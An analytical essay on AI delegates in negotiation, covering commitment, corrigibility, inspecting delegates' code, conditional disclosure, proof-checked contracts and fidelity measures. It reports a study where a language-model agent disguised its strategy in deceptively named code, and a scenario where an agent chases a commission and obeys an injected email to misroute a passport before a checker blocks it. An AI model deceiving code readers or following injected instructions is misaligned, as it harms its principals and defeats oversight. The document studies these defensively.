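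Polo and Tedeschi examine another obstacle to renegotiation, the money wasted in secret payments between a principal and an agent. If the waste grows with the size of the payment, the principals can design contracts that are never worth renegotiating, even if the waste is very small. Bribing a human agent plausibly wastes money in this way, since somebody has to hide the payment. Typing a new instruction to an AI wastes no money, so an AI delegate needs a lock on its instructions.

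Publicly announced contracts sometimes have an effect even when the parties can secretly renegotiate them. In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) studied agents with private information and found that whether they do depends on how each agent's best action responds to the other's, and on how the other side's actions directly affect the principal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ada's delegate does not reassure Ben in this way, because he does best to defect if he suspects that she has secretly changed its instructions.

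Merzoni suggests allowing renegotiation but making the final contract public before play begins. For example, a company could be required to deposit its managers' contracts in a public record or get shareholders to approve them. Ada could similarly revise her delegate until a deadline and then register the final version. Ben would still need technical proof that the registered version is the one in control.

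### How much control is enough

Ben may be willing to cooperate without being certain that the delegate is in control. Suppose Ada's delegate cooperates only if Ben's program does. With probability *p*, the delegate really controls her move. Otherwise she makes the move herself and defects. If Ben's program cooperates, his expected payoff is

3 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*.

If his program defects, the delegate and Ada both defect too, and he gets 1. He therefore gains by cooperating only if 3*p* is more than 1, so *p* must be more than one third. The threshold is this low because mutual cooperation is worth three times as much to him as mutual defection. If mutual cooperation were worth only 1.25, *p* would have to be more than 0.8.

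But a deal that meets the one-third threshold can still be unfair. At *p* = 0.5, Ben averages 1.5, while Ada averages 4 (half of 3 plus half of 5). This is the same division as in the lopsided program equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time. Ada gains by being bound as loosely as Ben will tolerate, and gains more if he overestimates how tightly she is bound.

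People exploit this kind of uncertainty. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an experiment in which a proposer either chose how to divide some money or let a third person choose. The recipient could veto the offer but couldn't check who had made it. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves but claimed to have delegated it. Ben should therefore not base his estimate of *p* on Ada's word.

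Suppose instead that the delegate makes the move, but Ada can override it after seeing that both sides have cooperated. She would gain 5 − 3 = 2 by switching to defection. To deter this, she and Ben could agree on a bond of size *b*, which she forfeits if she is caught. If the probability of detection is *d*, her expected loss, *d* × *b*, must be at least 2. With certain detection, a bond of 2 is just enough. The bond must be at least 4 if half of all overrides are detected, and at least 20 if one in ten are.

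In the car sale, Ada might take Ben's money and keep a car that is worth $6,000 to her. A bond of about $6,700 removes the temptation if the chance of detection is 90%, but at 10% she needs a bond of $60,000, which is impractical for a used car. Better detection therefore matters most to people who don't have much money to put up.

The person holding the bond can also be paid to release it. In Schelling's house example, the buyer could commit to a price of $16,000 by betting a third party $5,000 that they won't pay more. But the seller could then pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The deposit of 3 that made cooperation dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a similar weakness. Ada could secretly offer the holder 1 to return it even if she defects. She would then get 5 − 1 = 4 instead of the 3 she gets by cooperating, and the holder would get 1 instead of nothing.

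Schelling suggested making such bets with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. He also imagined institutions whose business depends on never renegotiating. Paying the forfeited bond to Ben would remove the holder's reason to collude with Ada, but would give Ben a reason to accuse her falsely.

Sometimes it may be enough to keep the principal from intervening during the game. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes behavioural experiments in which delegating to an autonomous agent seemed to work as a commitment. Participants couldn't change course partway through, so they had less chance to react emotionally to others' actions. The review also notes that delegation can lead to more selfish behaviour and even cheating, so locking in a delegate doesn't guarantee that it will cooperate.

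### Delegates tougher than the people they serve

A principal may prefer a delegate whose goals differ from their own. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, models two countries bargaining over how each will divide its spending between a shared benefit, such as lower carbon emissions, and private goods, such as health care. Without an agreement, each spends too little on the shared benefit because it ignores the gain to the other.

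When each country's delegate also decides what the country will do if the talks fail, each principal gains by choosing a delegate who cares less about emissions than the principal does. That delegate would do little if the talks failed, so the other side has more to lose and makes larger concessions. When both principals do this, the agreement provides less of the shared benefit than they would have negotiated in person. Both can end up worse off than if nobody had negotiated.

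The outcome improves if the principals themselves decide what happens when the talks fail. Both countries then do better than they would without bargaining, because a principal who dislikes the available delegates can always negotiate in person. At least one country still does worse than if both principals had represented themselves. Segendorff also cites an earlier result by Jones on dividing private goods, in which sending delegates never left both principals better off than negotiating for themselves.

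Competition between firms shows how this can become a Prisoner's Dilemma of its own. In a standard model discussed by Merzoni and by Polo and Tedeschi, owners pay their managers partly for sales, so the managers produce more than they would if paid only for profit. Suppose two firms make identical products at a cost of $100 each, and the price in dollars is 190 minus the total number sold. In the model, each owner then bases the manager's pay 82% on profit and 18% on revenue. The table gives the firms' profits in dollars before managers' pay, with firm A's first.

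| | B pays for profit only | B also pays for sales |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays for profit only** | 900, 900 | 576, 1,008 |
| **A also pays for sales** | 1,008, 576 | 648, 648 |

Each firm earns more by making its manager aggressive, whatever the other does, so both do it and each earns $648 instead of $900. Merzoni shows that the owners can avoid this if their contracts are public and they can renegotiate before production begins. Each can write a contract that its manager will accept only if both firms hold back production. If one firm tries to expand, the other's manager demands new terms, and both firms return to aggressive contracts. With these contracts, the firms could share the largest possible joint profit, about $1,012 each in this example, at their customers' expense.

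AI delegates make this tactic easy. Finding a stubborn human negotiator takes time, but Ada could make her delegate tougher by changing one number. Letting Ben inspect the delegate doesn't protect him, because the tactic works only if he can see how tough it is. If he has also sent a tough delegate, they may reach no agreement. Schelling describes the same danger when two people bargain by letter and each signs a final demand before the other's arrives. A buyer who can't go above $16,000 meets a seller who can't go below $19,000, even though the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. Delegates that read each other before committing could avoid this timing problem, but each principal would still want to lock in a demand first.

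### A delegate that its principal can still correct

Firmly binding a delegate conflicts with the common AI safety aim of ensuring that people can intervene when a system makes a mistake. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if authorised people can correct, modify or shut it down, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, treats this as a foundational safety property. *Human Control* (2023) quotes criteria that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. Under these criteria, a corrigible system must not deceive its programmers, should repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it, and must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even when it builds new systems.

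A delegate that met these criteria could leave Ben exposed just when Ada has most to gain by intervening. Others may be able to intervene too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that a developer, a deploying company, an operator and a user may all have some claim on what the delegate does. If three of them each independently have a 10% chance of interfering, the delegate has about a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of staying in control. Removing everyone's power to intervene would reassure Ben, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that it could leave people with no recourse when the stakes are high.

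Part of the conflict disappears if the agreement can remain in force without the delegate. Ben needs Ada's side of the deal to stand, but he doesn't need her delegate to keep running. Shutting it down before either side commits could mean there is no deal, leaving each of them with 1. Once both have committed, the arena already has their moves, so shutting down the delegate changes nothing. The danger is a shutdown after Ben has committed but before Ada has, so the arena should accept both commitments together or neither.

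Ada could also keep the power to stop her delegate without being able to make it cheat. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which obeys any instruction, even a malicious one. A corrigible delegate could accept a shutdown but refuse an order to take Ben's money and keep the car. According to the survey, no one has yet solved the problem of building agents that are corrigible but still resist misuse.

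A limited mandate reduces the harm a mistake can do. Ada might authorise her delegate to sell one car for at least $6,000 and to make no other promises. If the delegate misunderstands what she wants, she can lose the car but not her house. Ben can read the mandate and know that any decision within it stands. Segendorff's model suggests also letting the delegate sign an agreement but not decide what Ada does if the talks fail, which would make the delegate less useful for threats.

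A cooling-off period before signing would let Ada correct the delegate without breaking a promise. The delegates could agree on provisional terms and give both principals a day to reject them, and nobody would hand over anything until the day had passed. During that day the delegate is in effect only an adviser. Ada might also reject a good deal in the hope of a better one, so the parties may need to limit how often anyone can send the terms back. A cooling-off period after signing is riskier for Ben, who would have to wait until it ended before doing his part.

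Escrow lets Ada keep control of the delegate but not of what it has promised. Once a third party holds the car keys and the payment, she can't get either back by changing the delegate's instructions.

An expiry date on the delegate's authority limits how long Ada has to live with a bad decision, but it must leave both sides enough time to do what they agreed to. The AI system in Nardo's example, whose payment comes after 2028, couldn't rely on a human's delegate whose authority ends in 2027. As the expiry date approaches, Ada could also delay until it passes, so promises made before that date should remain binding after it.

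The conflict is hardest to avoid with long promises about things that nobody can hold in escrow, such as keeping Ben's secret for ten years. If Ada can still override the promise, Ben needs a bond large enough to outweigh what she might gain by talking, and that gain may grow over time. If she can't, she is bound for the full ten years even if her delegate made a mistake in agreeing.

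## What it takes for a delegate to be inspectable

Even a delegate that binds Ada is of little use to Ben unless he can tell what it will decide. In the theorems about program equilibrium, he can work that out from a few lines of text. A real delegate would have several parts, and Ben would learn something different from each.

### What there is to read

Suppose Ada's delegate is a language model that leaves the final decision to a short program. Ben might ask to see the program, the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced), the instructions Ada typed, or a record of how the delegate has behaved.

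Ben can draw the firmest conclusions from the delegate's program. If nothing else can affect the decision, he can work out what the delegate will do in any situation, or leave the checking to a proof-searching program like DUPOC. But even a short program can be hard to check. Duclaux and colleagues describe one that cooperates with everybody except one particular program. It searches for a proof that its counterpart is that program and cooperates if it finds none. A person can easily see that it will cooperate with DUPOC. But DUPOC needs a proof that the search fails, and such a proof can be longer than the search. Whether one fits within DUPOC's limit depends on an unsolved problem in logic, so DUPOC might defect against a program that cooperates with it. Whoever writes a delegate can reduce this risk by making cooperation depend on finding something rather than on failing to find it.

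The weights determine how the model responds to any input, but nobody can tell how it will behave by reading them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* why one neural network can't usefully take another's weights as input. The reading network would have to be big enough to take in the other one, so if each has to read the other, both have to keep growing. The weights also have no fixed meaning. Rearranging a network's internal units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does, and two networks trained from different starting points can behave alike with completely different weights. Ben can check whether two files of weights are identical, but if they aren't, he learns almost nothing about how differently the two models will behave.

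Ada's instructions show what she asked for, but the delegate might not follow them. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that an agent can make mistakes, be misled by something it reads, or pursue different interests.

A record of behaviour shows what the delegate did, but only in situations that have already come up. A delegate that has honoured 500 deals, all worth less than $1,000, might still break every deal above $1,000. Suppose Ada can always replace her program with one that looks the same to Ben but makes whatever move she likes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium where neither side randomises its choice of program, she then makes the move that is best for her given his. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means she defects, so Ben does too. For the same reason, tests of a delegate reassure Ben only if the delegate can't tell the real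 negotiation from a test.

Ben can learn more by combining these sources. If the weights and instructions match those that produced the record, he knows that Ada hasn't swapped the delegate for another. But the delegate may still behave differently when more money is at stake.

### Easy to check or able to understand

In the car sale, a program of a few lines can hold Ada's minimum price and a rule for splitting the difference, but it leaves out most of what she cares about. She might take $300 less from a neighbour, let someone she trusts pay next month, or accept a good bicycle as part of the price. A language model could take all of this into account after reading a few paragraphs from her, but Ben couldn't work out from those paragraphs which offers the model would accept.

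Ada could add a line to the program for each of her wishes, but ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty in more than a million. If the program is well organised, Ben doesn't have to check every combination separately, but its author still has to decide what happens when two wishes conflict. The program will also lack anything Ada forgot to mention, which a language model might have guessed.

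One compromise is to have a language model write the short program. Ada explains what she wants, the model turns her explanation into code, and Ben inspects only the code. He doesn't have to understand the model, because it has no influence once the program is finished.

The code may not do what Ada wants, because she left something out of her explanation, the model misinterpreted it, or the code has a bug. These mistakes mostly harm Ada. Ben's risk is that he, or the model that reads the code for him, misinterprets what the code does.

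### Language models as writers and readers of delegates

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models write and read such programs. To test writing, they had copies of the model Kimi-K2 play each other in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points.

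Each pairing played ten runs of ten matches. Before every match, the model wrote a strategy in plain language and then, in a separate step, turned it into a Python program. From the second match on, it could study the program its opponent had used in the previous match. The programs could also examine each other's current code during play. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive the opponent where that would help.

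One of the deceptive agents shows how a program can mislead its readers. Before its ninth match in the Coin Game, the agent worked out that its opponent always followed a simple, predictable rule. It planned to simulate the opponent's next move and choose the best reply, while hiding this from anyone reading the code. The program would reuse parts of the opponent's own code to look "harmless and familiar", make the real decision inside a function called "naive_greedy_move", and never mention simulation or looking ahead. The agent's plain-language plan described all of this, but the opponent saw only the code.

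The deceptive agents didn't score much higher than their opponents. All three types scored highest against the cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which higher-scoring types multiply. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were each stable.

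These results are only weak evidence that reading code made cooperation possible. Each match of the Prisoner's Dilemma lasted ten rounds, so a program could reward or punish its opponent's earlier moves without reading its code. The programs examined each other's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they relied more on the history of play. Ada and Ben would have no such history in a single deal.

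For the reading test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner collected 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines each. Twelve language models predicted from the code whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated, and the researchers checked the predictions by running the programs. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and strategy names, and 84.2% when they had replaced almost every name in the code with a random string. The models did worse on the 85 programs that involve chance. They did much better when asked to reason step by step, which raised the accuracy of Mistral Small, one of the weaker models, from 40.2% to 79.7% on the unaltered programs.

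Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but average accuracy could still mislead Ben. Nobody wrote these 239 programs to fool the models reading them, and o4-mini still misjudged 12% of them, or about 29. If Ada knows which model Ben uses, she can test many programs on it and submit one that it mistakes for a cooperator. Ben needs to know how well his model does on the programs that a dishonest counterpart would choose. The random names don't test this either, because they only remove clues, while a name like "naive_greedy_move" gives a false one.

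Lin and colleagues used a language model, o4-mini, to read one player's program and write the best reply to it. They call the model an approximate interpreter because it estimates what the code does instead of proving it. After writing a reply, o4-mini runs the two programs together and revises the reply using the scores and any error messages. Then the players swap roles.

The method worked well in three simple games where two players earn the most by choosing matching or complementary actions. In one, the players could earn 11 each by choosing the best pair of actions but lose 30 each by choosing badly, and the programs reached the best total of 22 almost immediately. They also reached the best total of 6 in an easier game and found the best outcome of the third after a single update. In a harder task, where two players moved around a grid and picked up food together, the average score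 fluctuated and fell in the later stages, and some programs contained errors that stopped them from running.

The players in these tasks were on the same side, so they had no reason to deceive each other. Lin and colleagues say that sharing complete source code makes sense where nobody has an incentive to deceive, but Ada and Ben do have that incentive.

The language model also reads the other program, which is already fixed, before writing a reply, so their finished programs don't read each other. Two delegates that had to interpret each other during the negotiation would each need something like a language model inside. Predicting such a delegate would then require predicting its language model, which is the problem the short program was meant to solve.

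### Seeing only part of a delegate

Many inspections will give Ben some information but not certainty. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its counterpart instead of the counterpart's text. The belief is a list of the programs the counterpart might be, with a probability for each. A program adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with if it could identify them, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called its caution.

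Suppose Ben's delegate is a version of DUPOC with a caution of 0.8. From what it can see, there is a 50% chance that Ada's delegate is the same kind of program, a 35% chance that it always cooperates and a 15% chance that it always defects. Ben's delegate would cooperate with either of the first two, and their combined probability is 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85. This is above 0.8, so it cooperates. With a caution of 0.9, it would defect. Unlike the original DUPOC, this version can cooperate with a program that is going to defect. If Ada's delegate always defects, Ben gets 0.

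Duclaux and colleagues tried this with a set of eight programs. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that the information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Programs were hard to tell apart if they behaved similarly in one version of the experiment, and if they had similar code in the other. For each combination of transparency and caution, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs multiply.

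Full cooperation appeared suddenly. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, both sides defected in every equilibrium when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency:

- With a caution of 0.5, full cooperation began at a transparency of 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code.
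- With a caution of 1, which means cooperating only when certain, it required complete transparency in both versions.

If delegates behave in this way, making Ada's delegate somewhat easier to read may achieve nothing. Raising transparency from 0.2 to 0.4 would make no difference to programs with a caution of 0.8, but a further small increase could change the outcome completely. If Ben insists on certainty, neither of them gains from partial disclosure.

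The exact thresholds are a poor guide to real delegates. In the experiment, each program's counterpart was one of eight known programs, whereas Ada could submit something Ben had never seen. The calculations also assume that certain proof searches fail. Whether they do is unknown, because it depends on the same unsolved problem in logic that limits DUPOC. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed instead that these searches succeed, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

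### What an inspection gives away

A readable delegate can also cost Ada money. Her delegate holds her minimum price of $6,000. If Ben's delegate can read that number and then make one final offer, it will offer $6,000 or a dollar more. Since the car is worth $8,000 to Ben, he gets all or nearly all of the $2,000 gain from the sale. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines situations of this kind, assuming that someone who learns the other party's private information will set terms that leave the other party no better off than refusing. It also shows that, in some equilibria, a party that can prove something about itself does worse than if it had no way to disclose evidence.

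The arena, where delegates negotiate in secret and only the outcome is released, doesn't solve this problem. Ben can't see Ada's minimum, but his delegate can, and it can use that minimum against her before the price is released.

Ada would do better if her delegate revealed the number only to a delegate whose code commits it to splitting the difference. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) develops a theory of this kind of disclosure. In the paper's example, two countries, North and South, are close to war over a territory worth 100. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. South has an 80% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak, so it expects 80 − 10 = 70 from a war if it is strong and 20 − 10 = 10 if it is weak.

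North thinks the two cases are equally likely. It can offer South a share of 70, which South will accept in either case, and keep 30. Or it can offer 10, which only a weak South will accept. North then keeps 90 if South is weak. If South is strong, they fight, and North expects 20 − 10 = 10. The low offer averages 50, which is more than 30, so North makes it, and there is a war if South is strong.

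South could invite inspectors to see how strong it is, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which North could then attack. A strong South would get its offer of 70 and lose part of it in the attack, so it refuses the inspection and the countries go to war.

Conditional disclosure lets North and South avoid war. South's program admits the inspectors only if North's program is committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering a little more than South could expect from a war, say 75 if South is strong and 15 if it is weak. South gains 5 in either case. North keeps 25 or 85, an average of 55 instead of 50.

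Di Giovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for games like this. Conditional disclosure can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure if the others punished them while keeping their own information secret. The proof uses programs that reveal their information only to players who submitted the agreed program, and punish anyone who didn't. Without verified disclosure, players are limited to agreements in which nobody would gain by lying.

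Di Giovanni and Clifton also describe programs that achieve nearly the same result by simulating each other, so they don't need to match exactly. These programs must be unable to detect how many layers of simulation they are in, because otherwise a program could cooperate whenever it detected a simulation and defect in the real game. Like the simulating programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, they sometimes cooperate unconditionally. They also sometimes reveal information unconditionally, which leaves them slightly open to exploitation.

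The theorem assumes that nobody can disclose anything false. Inspectors can count tanks, and Ada could prove the car's condition with a garage's signed service record. But she can still give her delegate a false minimum price, as she could in the arena, and conditional disclosure would only pass that false price on to the other side.

How the delegate stores its information also matters. If South could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it wouldn't need conditions. A strong South would want to show its strength, so North could assume that any South that refused was weak. Ada's delegate could keep the service record in one file and her minimum in another, and open only the first. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), warns that this may be impossible with a neural network that has no clearly separate parts, because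 sharing all its weights could expose information that the other side can exploit.

### Checking actions instead of the agent

Ciliberto and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require looking inside the agent. The two parties write their agreement in a precise formal language. The agent works inside a closed environment called the Airlock, which holds whatever the agreement protects, such as money or documents. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action will keep to the agreement. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The agent can be as large and opaque as its owner likes, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

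Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which belongs to the agency. The contract sets three conditions that must hold at every moment:

- The agent may commit no more than €2,000, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the designated consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

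When the parties sign, they choose an AI model to rate the hotels from photos and reviews, and they choose the wording of its instructions. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 fee for the agency. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the agency receives the €300 without needing the family's approval. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

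Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with an agent that misbehaves. It tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed, and the Airlock rejects it. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, but the Airlock has recorded the first answer and returns the same 5. The agent then books the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for €900.

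Later the agent downloads an email telling it to send the passport to an unfamiliar address, and it tries to obey. The Airlock rejects this too, because the address isn't the consulate's. It also rejects an attempt to collect the €300 while the visa is still pending. The Airlock only has to check that the agent has supplied a valid proof, so it doesn't have to detect the commission or identify the email as a trick.

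Each proof covers only the agent's next action, not its whole plan, but it has to account for everything that could happen during that action, including things the agent can't see. The Airlock relies on a description of each tool's possible effects, which the parties review before signing. After the Aurora booking, €1,100 of the budget is left. If the description of a booking tool allowed for a fee of up to €150 on top of the price, a €1,000 booking could cost €1,150, so the Airlock would reject it even if hotels rarely charged the fee.

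Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold from the start of the contract to its end, whatever the agent tries to do. They also prove that the agency can collect its fee only by reaching the goal. They wrote the proofs in Lean, so a computer has checked them. The guarantees depend on several assumptions, none of them about the agent:

| What the family must trust | What could happen otherwise |
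|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | The agent overspends by submitting a faulty proof |
| The tool descriptions include everything the tools can do | A hotel charges a fee that no proof allowed for |
| The Airlock's own routine for starting and ending the contract keeps to the conditions | The deadline passes and the family gets no refund |
| The Airlock runs as designed | The agent finds a way to copy the passport |
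| The Airlock's records match the world | A room that the Airlock lists as booked is no longer available |

The parties can use attestation, a signed statement about which software is running, to check that the Airlock is the one they agreed to. The other assumptions, such as that a hotel will honour its bookings and a payment company will respect its limits, take more work to check. But the parties can examine these things once and then use the same arrangement with any agent, whereas they would have to inspect every new delegate.

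The formal contract might also fail to express what the parties meant. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, so the agent could satisfy every condition and still arrange a useless trip. A hotel could also write its description to get a higher rating from the model that evaluates it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest having other AI systems look for useless results that a draft contract would allow, so that the parties can correct the draft before signing. They haven't yet tested how well any of this works, including whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough to be useful.

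The contract can stop the agent from doing harm, but it can't make the agent do its job. If the agent does nothing, the family gets its €300 back but has no trip. In the car sale, the Airlock could act as the escrow, releasing Ben's money only when the car becomes his. Ada could still refuse to sell, but then she would keep the car and Ben would get his money back. For a trade like this, Ben doesn't need to know how Ada's delegate thinks, because he can judge the final terms however the delegates reach them.

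This works only for things the Airlock controls. If the Airlock holds the documents needed to transfer the car, Ada's delegate can't sell the car to Ben and then to somebody else. But if Ada has the documents at home, she can sell the car herself even while her delegate keeps to the contract.

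## How to measure whether a delegate is faithful

A formal contract can keep Ada's delegate within limits, but the delegate may still choose deals that she wouldn't. Fidelity is how closely its choices match what she wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proposed a way to quantify it. The paper's model separates fidelity from the delegate's skill and from how well the delegates work together, both of which also affect how a person fares.

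### Two games over the same moves

In a delegation game, only the delegates choose actions, but each outcome has one set of payoffs for the delegates and another for their principals. In Sourbut and colleagues' example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car's payoff is 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road. If both cars choose the same route, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Suppose the passengers are Ada and Ben, who also care about other things.

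| Routes | Worth to Ada's car, Ben's car | Worth to Ada, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Ada's car takes the motorway, Ben's the beach road | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Ada's car takes the beach road, Ben's the motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Both take the beach road | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whichever road the other takes, so both take the motorway, and the passengers get 2 and 3. If Ada's car had valued the beach road as she does, it would have taken that road, and the passengers would have got 4 and 6.

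### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

Individual alignment (IA) is the similarity between a delegate's preferences and its principal's. It equals 1 − *d*/2, where *d* is the distance between the two sets of preferences on a common scale. The score is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for exactly opposite ones.

Individual capability (IC) is how well a delegate pursues its own goals, good or bad, given what the others do. It equals 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is the fraction of the range between the delegate's worst and best attainable results that it fails to get. Suppose Ada's delegate cares only about profit and, given how Ben's delegate bargains, could have made anything from $0 to $2,000. If it makes $1,500, then *ε* is 0.25 and its capability is 0.75.

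Collective alignment (CA) measures how much the delegates want the same things. It is 1 minus their average distance from an imaginary delegate that cares only about the group's total payoff, with more weight on delegates whose payoffs vary more. In Ada and Ben's Prisoner's Dilemma, CA is only about 0.08, because they disagree sharply about the two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects.

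Collective capability (CC) is the fraction of the gap between selfish play and the best joint result that the delegates close. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish play gives an average of 1 and full cooperation gives 3, so capable delegates that always reach an average of at least 2 have a CC of 0.5. The definition allows any means of cooperating, including commitments, communication and institutions, so two programs that read each other's code and reliably cooperate would score 1.

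The four measures are independent, so fixing any three does not constrain the fourth. In tests, real systems have also been capable without being faithful. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a set of tasks for AI agents that operate phones, the best agent completed 91.6% of the required actions but only 69.4% of the decisions that depended on the particular user.

### Alignment worked out on four deals

Suppose four deals are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 to Ada, and 0, 2, 1 and 3 to her delegate. The raw numbers can't be compared directly, because multiplying all of Ada's values by ten, or adding five to each, would leave her choices the same. Both sets therefore need standardising, in the way Sourbut and colleagues do it in their simulations:

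1. Subtract the mean, 1.5. Ada's values become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the delegate's become −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5.
2. Divide by the length, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. For both sets this is √5, or about 2.24.

| Deal | Ada's value | Delegate's value | Ada's, standardised | Delegate's, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −0.22 | 0.22 |
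| C | 2 | 1 | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The standardised values differ by about 0.45 on deals B and C and are the same on the others. The distance is √(0.45² + 0.45²), or about 0.63, so the alignment is 1 − 0.63/2, or about 0.68. *STARC* (2023) similarly standardises the goals of learning systems before measuring the distance between them.

A delegate whose preferences had no correlation with Ada's would score 0.29, so a score of 0.68 is only a little over halfway from there to a perfect score.

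The score also doesn't show where the disagreement lies. Ada and her delegate both rank deal D first, so if Ben will accept any of the four, she loses nothing. If he rules out D, the delegate picks B, and she gets 1 instead of 2. A delegate that confuses C and D instead also has an alignment of 0.68, but it passes over her favourite deal even when Ben would accept it. Sourbut and colleagues consider giving more weight to likely outcomes. They keep some weight on every outcome, though, because which ones occur depends on how well the delegates play, and they want to measure that separately.

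The alignment score also depends on the choice of distance. With the method above, Ada's self-driving car scores about 0.24 for alignment with its passenger, and Ben's scores about 0.90. Sourbut and colleagues work the same example with a distance that makes the arithmetic easier and get 0.33 and 0.83, so scores from different methods shouldn't be compared.

### How much the principals can lose

The main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' loss, the gap between the best average payoff they could have had and the one they get:

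loss ≤ unfaithfulness + *r* × (mistakes + failure to cooperate) + uneven weighting

Here *r* converts the delegates' units into those of the principals. Below, a hat marks a quantity belonging to the principals, and *n* is the number of principals.

| Term | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | ŵ* − ŵ | The principals' best possible average payoff, minus their actual one |
| Unfaithfulness | (4*K*/*n*) × the sum of m̂ × (1 − IA) | Each delegate's misalignment, counting for more if its principal's payoffs vary more (m̂). *K* depends on the distance used and is 1 for the one above |
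| Mistakes | w₀ − w_ε | How much lower the worst equilibrium can be because the delegates don't always choose their best reply |
| Failure to cooperate | (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀) | The part of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best joint result that the delegates leave open |
| Uneven weighting | R | The effect of delegates trading one principal's interests against another's at the wrong rate |

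In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the delegates are faithful and capable but unable to cooperate, every term is zero except failure to cooperate, which is (1 − 0) × (3 − 1) = 2, the amount each principal loses by getting 1 instead of 3.

The limit is much looser when delegates are unfaithful. If Ada's and Ben's delegates each have the alignment of 0.68 calculated above, the unfaithfulness term alone allows an average loss of about 2.8, and the range from the worst deal to the best is 3. To guarantee that the loss from unfaithfulness is at most a tenth of that range, both delegates would need an alignment of about 0.97. So the theorem identifies what can go wrong, but with a middling alignment score it rules out almost none of Ada's possible loss.

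Collective alignment matters mainly in a separate result, which bounds the gap between the best average the group can reach and the ideal in which everyone gets their favourite outcome at once. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that ideal is 5 each, which the players cannot reach however skilled or cooperative they are.

### Faithful delegates, poor results

Perfect fidelity doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because a delegate with exactly Ada's preferences also has her reasons to defect. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be almost as large as the payoffs allow. Suppose mutual cooperation gives 99 each, mutual defection gives 1 each, and a lone defector gets 100 while the other player gets 0. Two perfectly faithful and capable delegates both defect, and each principal gets 98 less than if both had cooperated.

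This can happen even if the principals want nearly the same thing. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two travellers each claim between $2 and $100 for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both the lower claim, but adds $2 for the traveller who made it and deducts $2 from the other. Each gains by claiming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2. Sourbut and colleagues show that as the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1, yet the players lose nearly everything they could have had.

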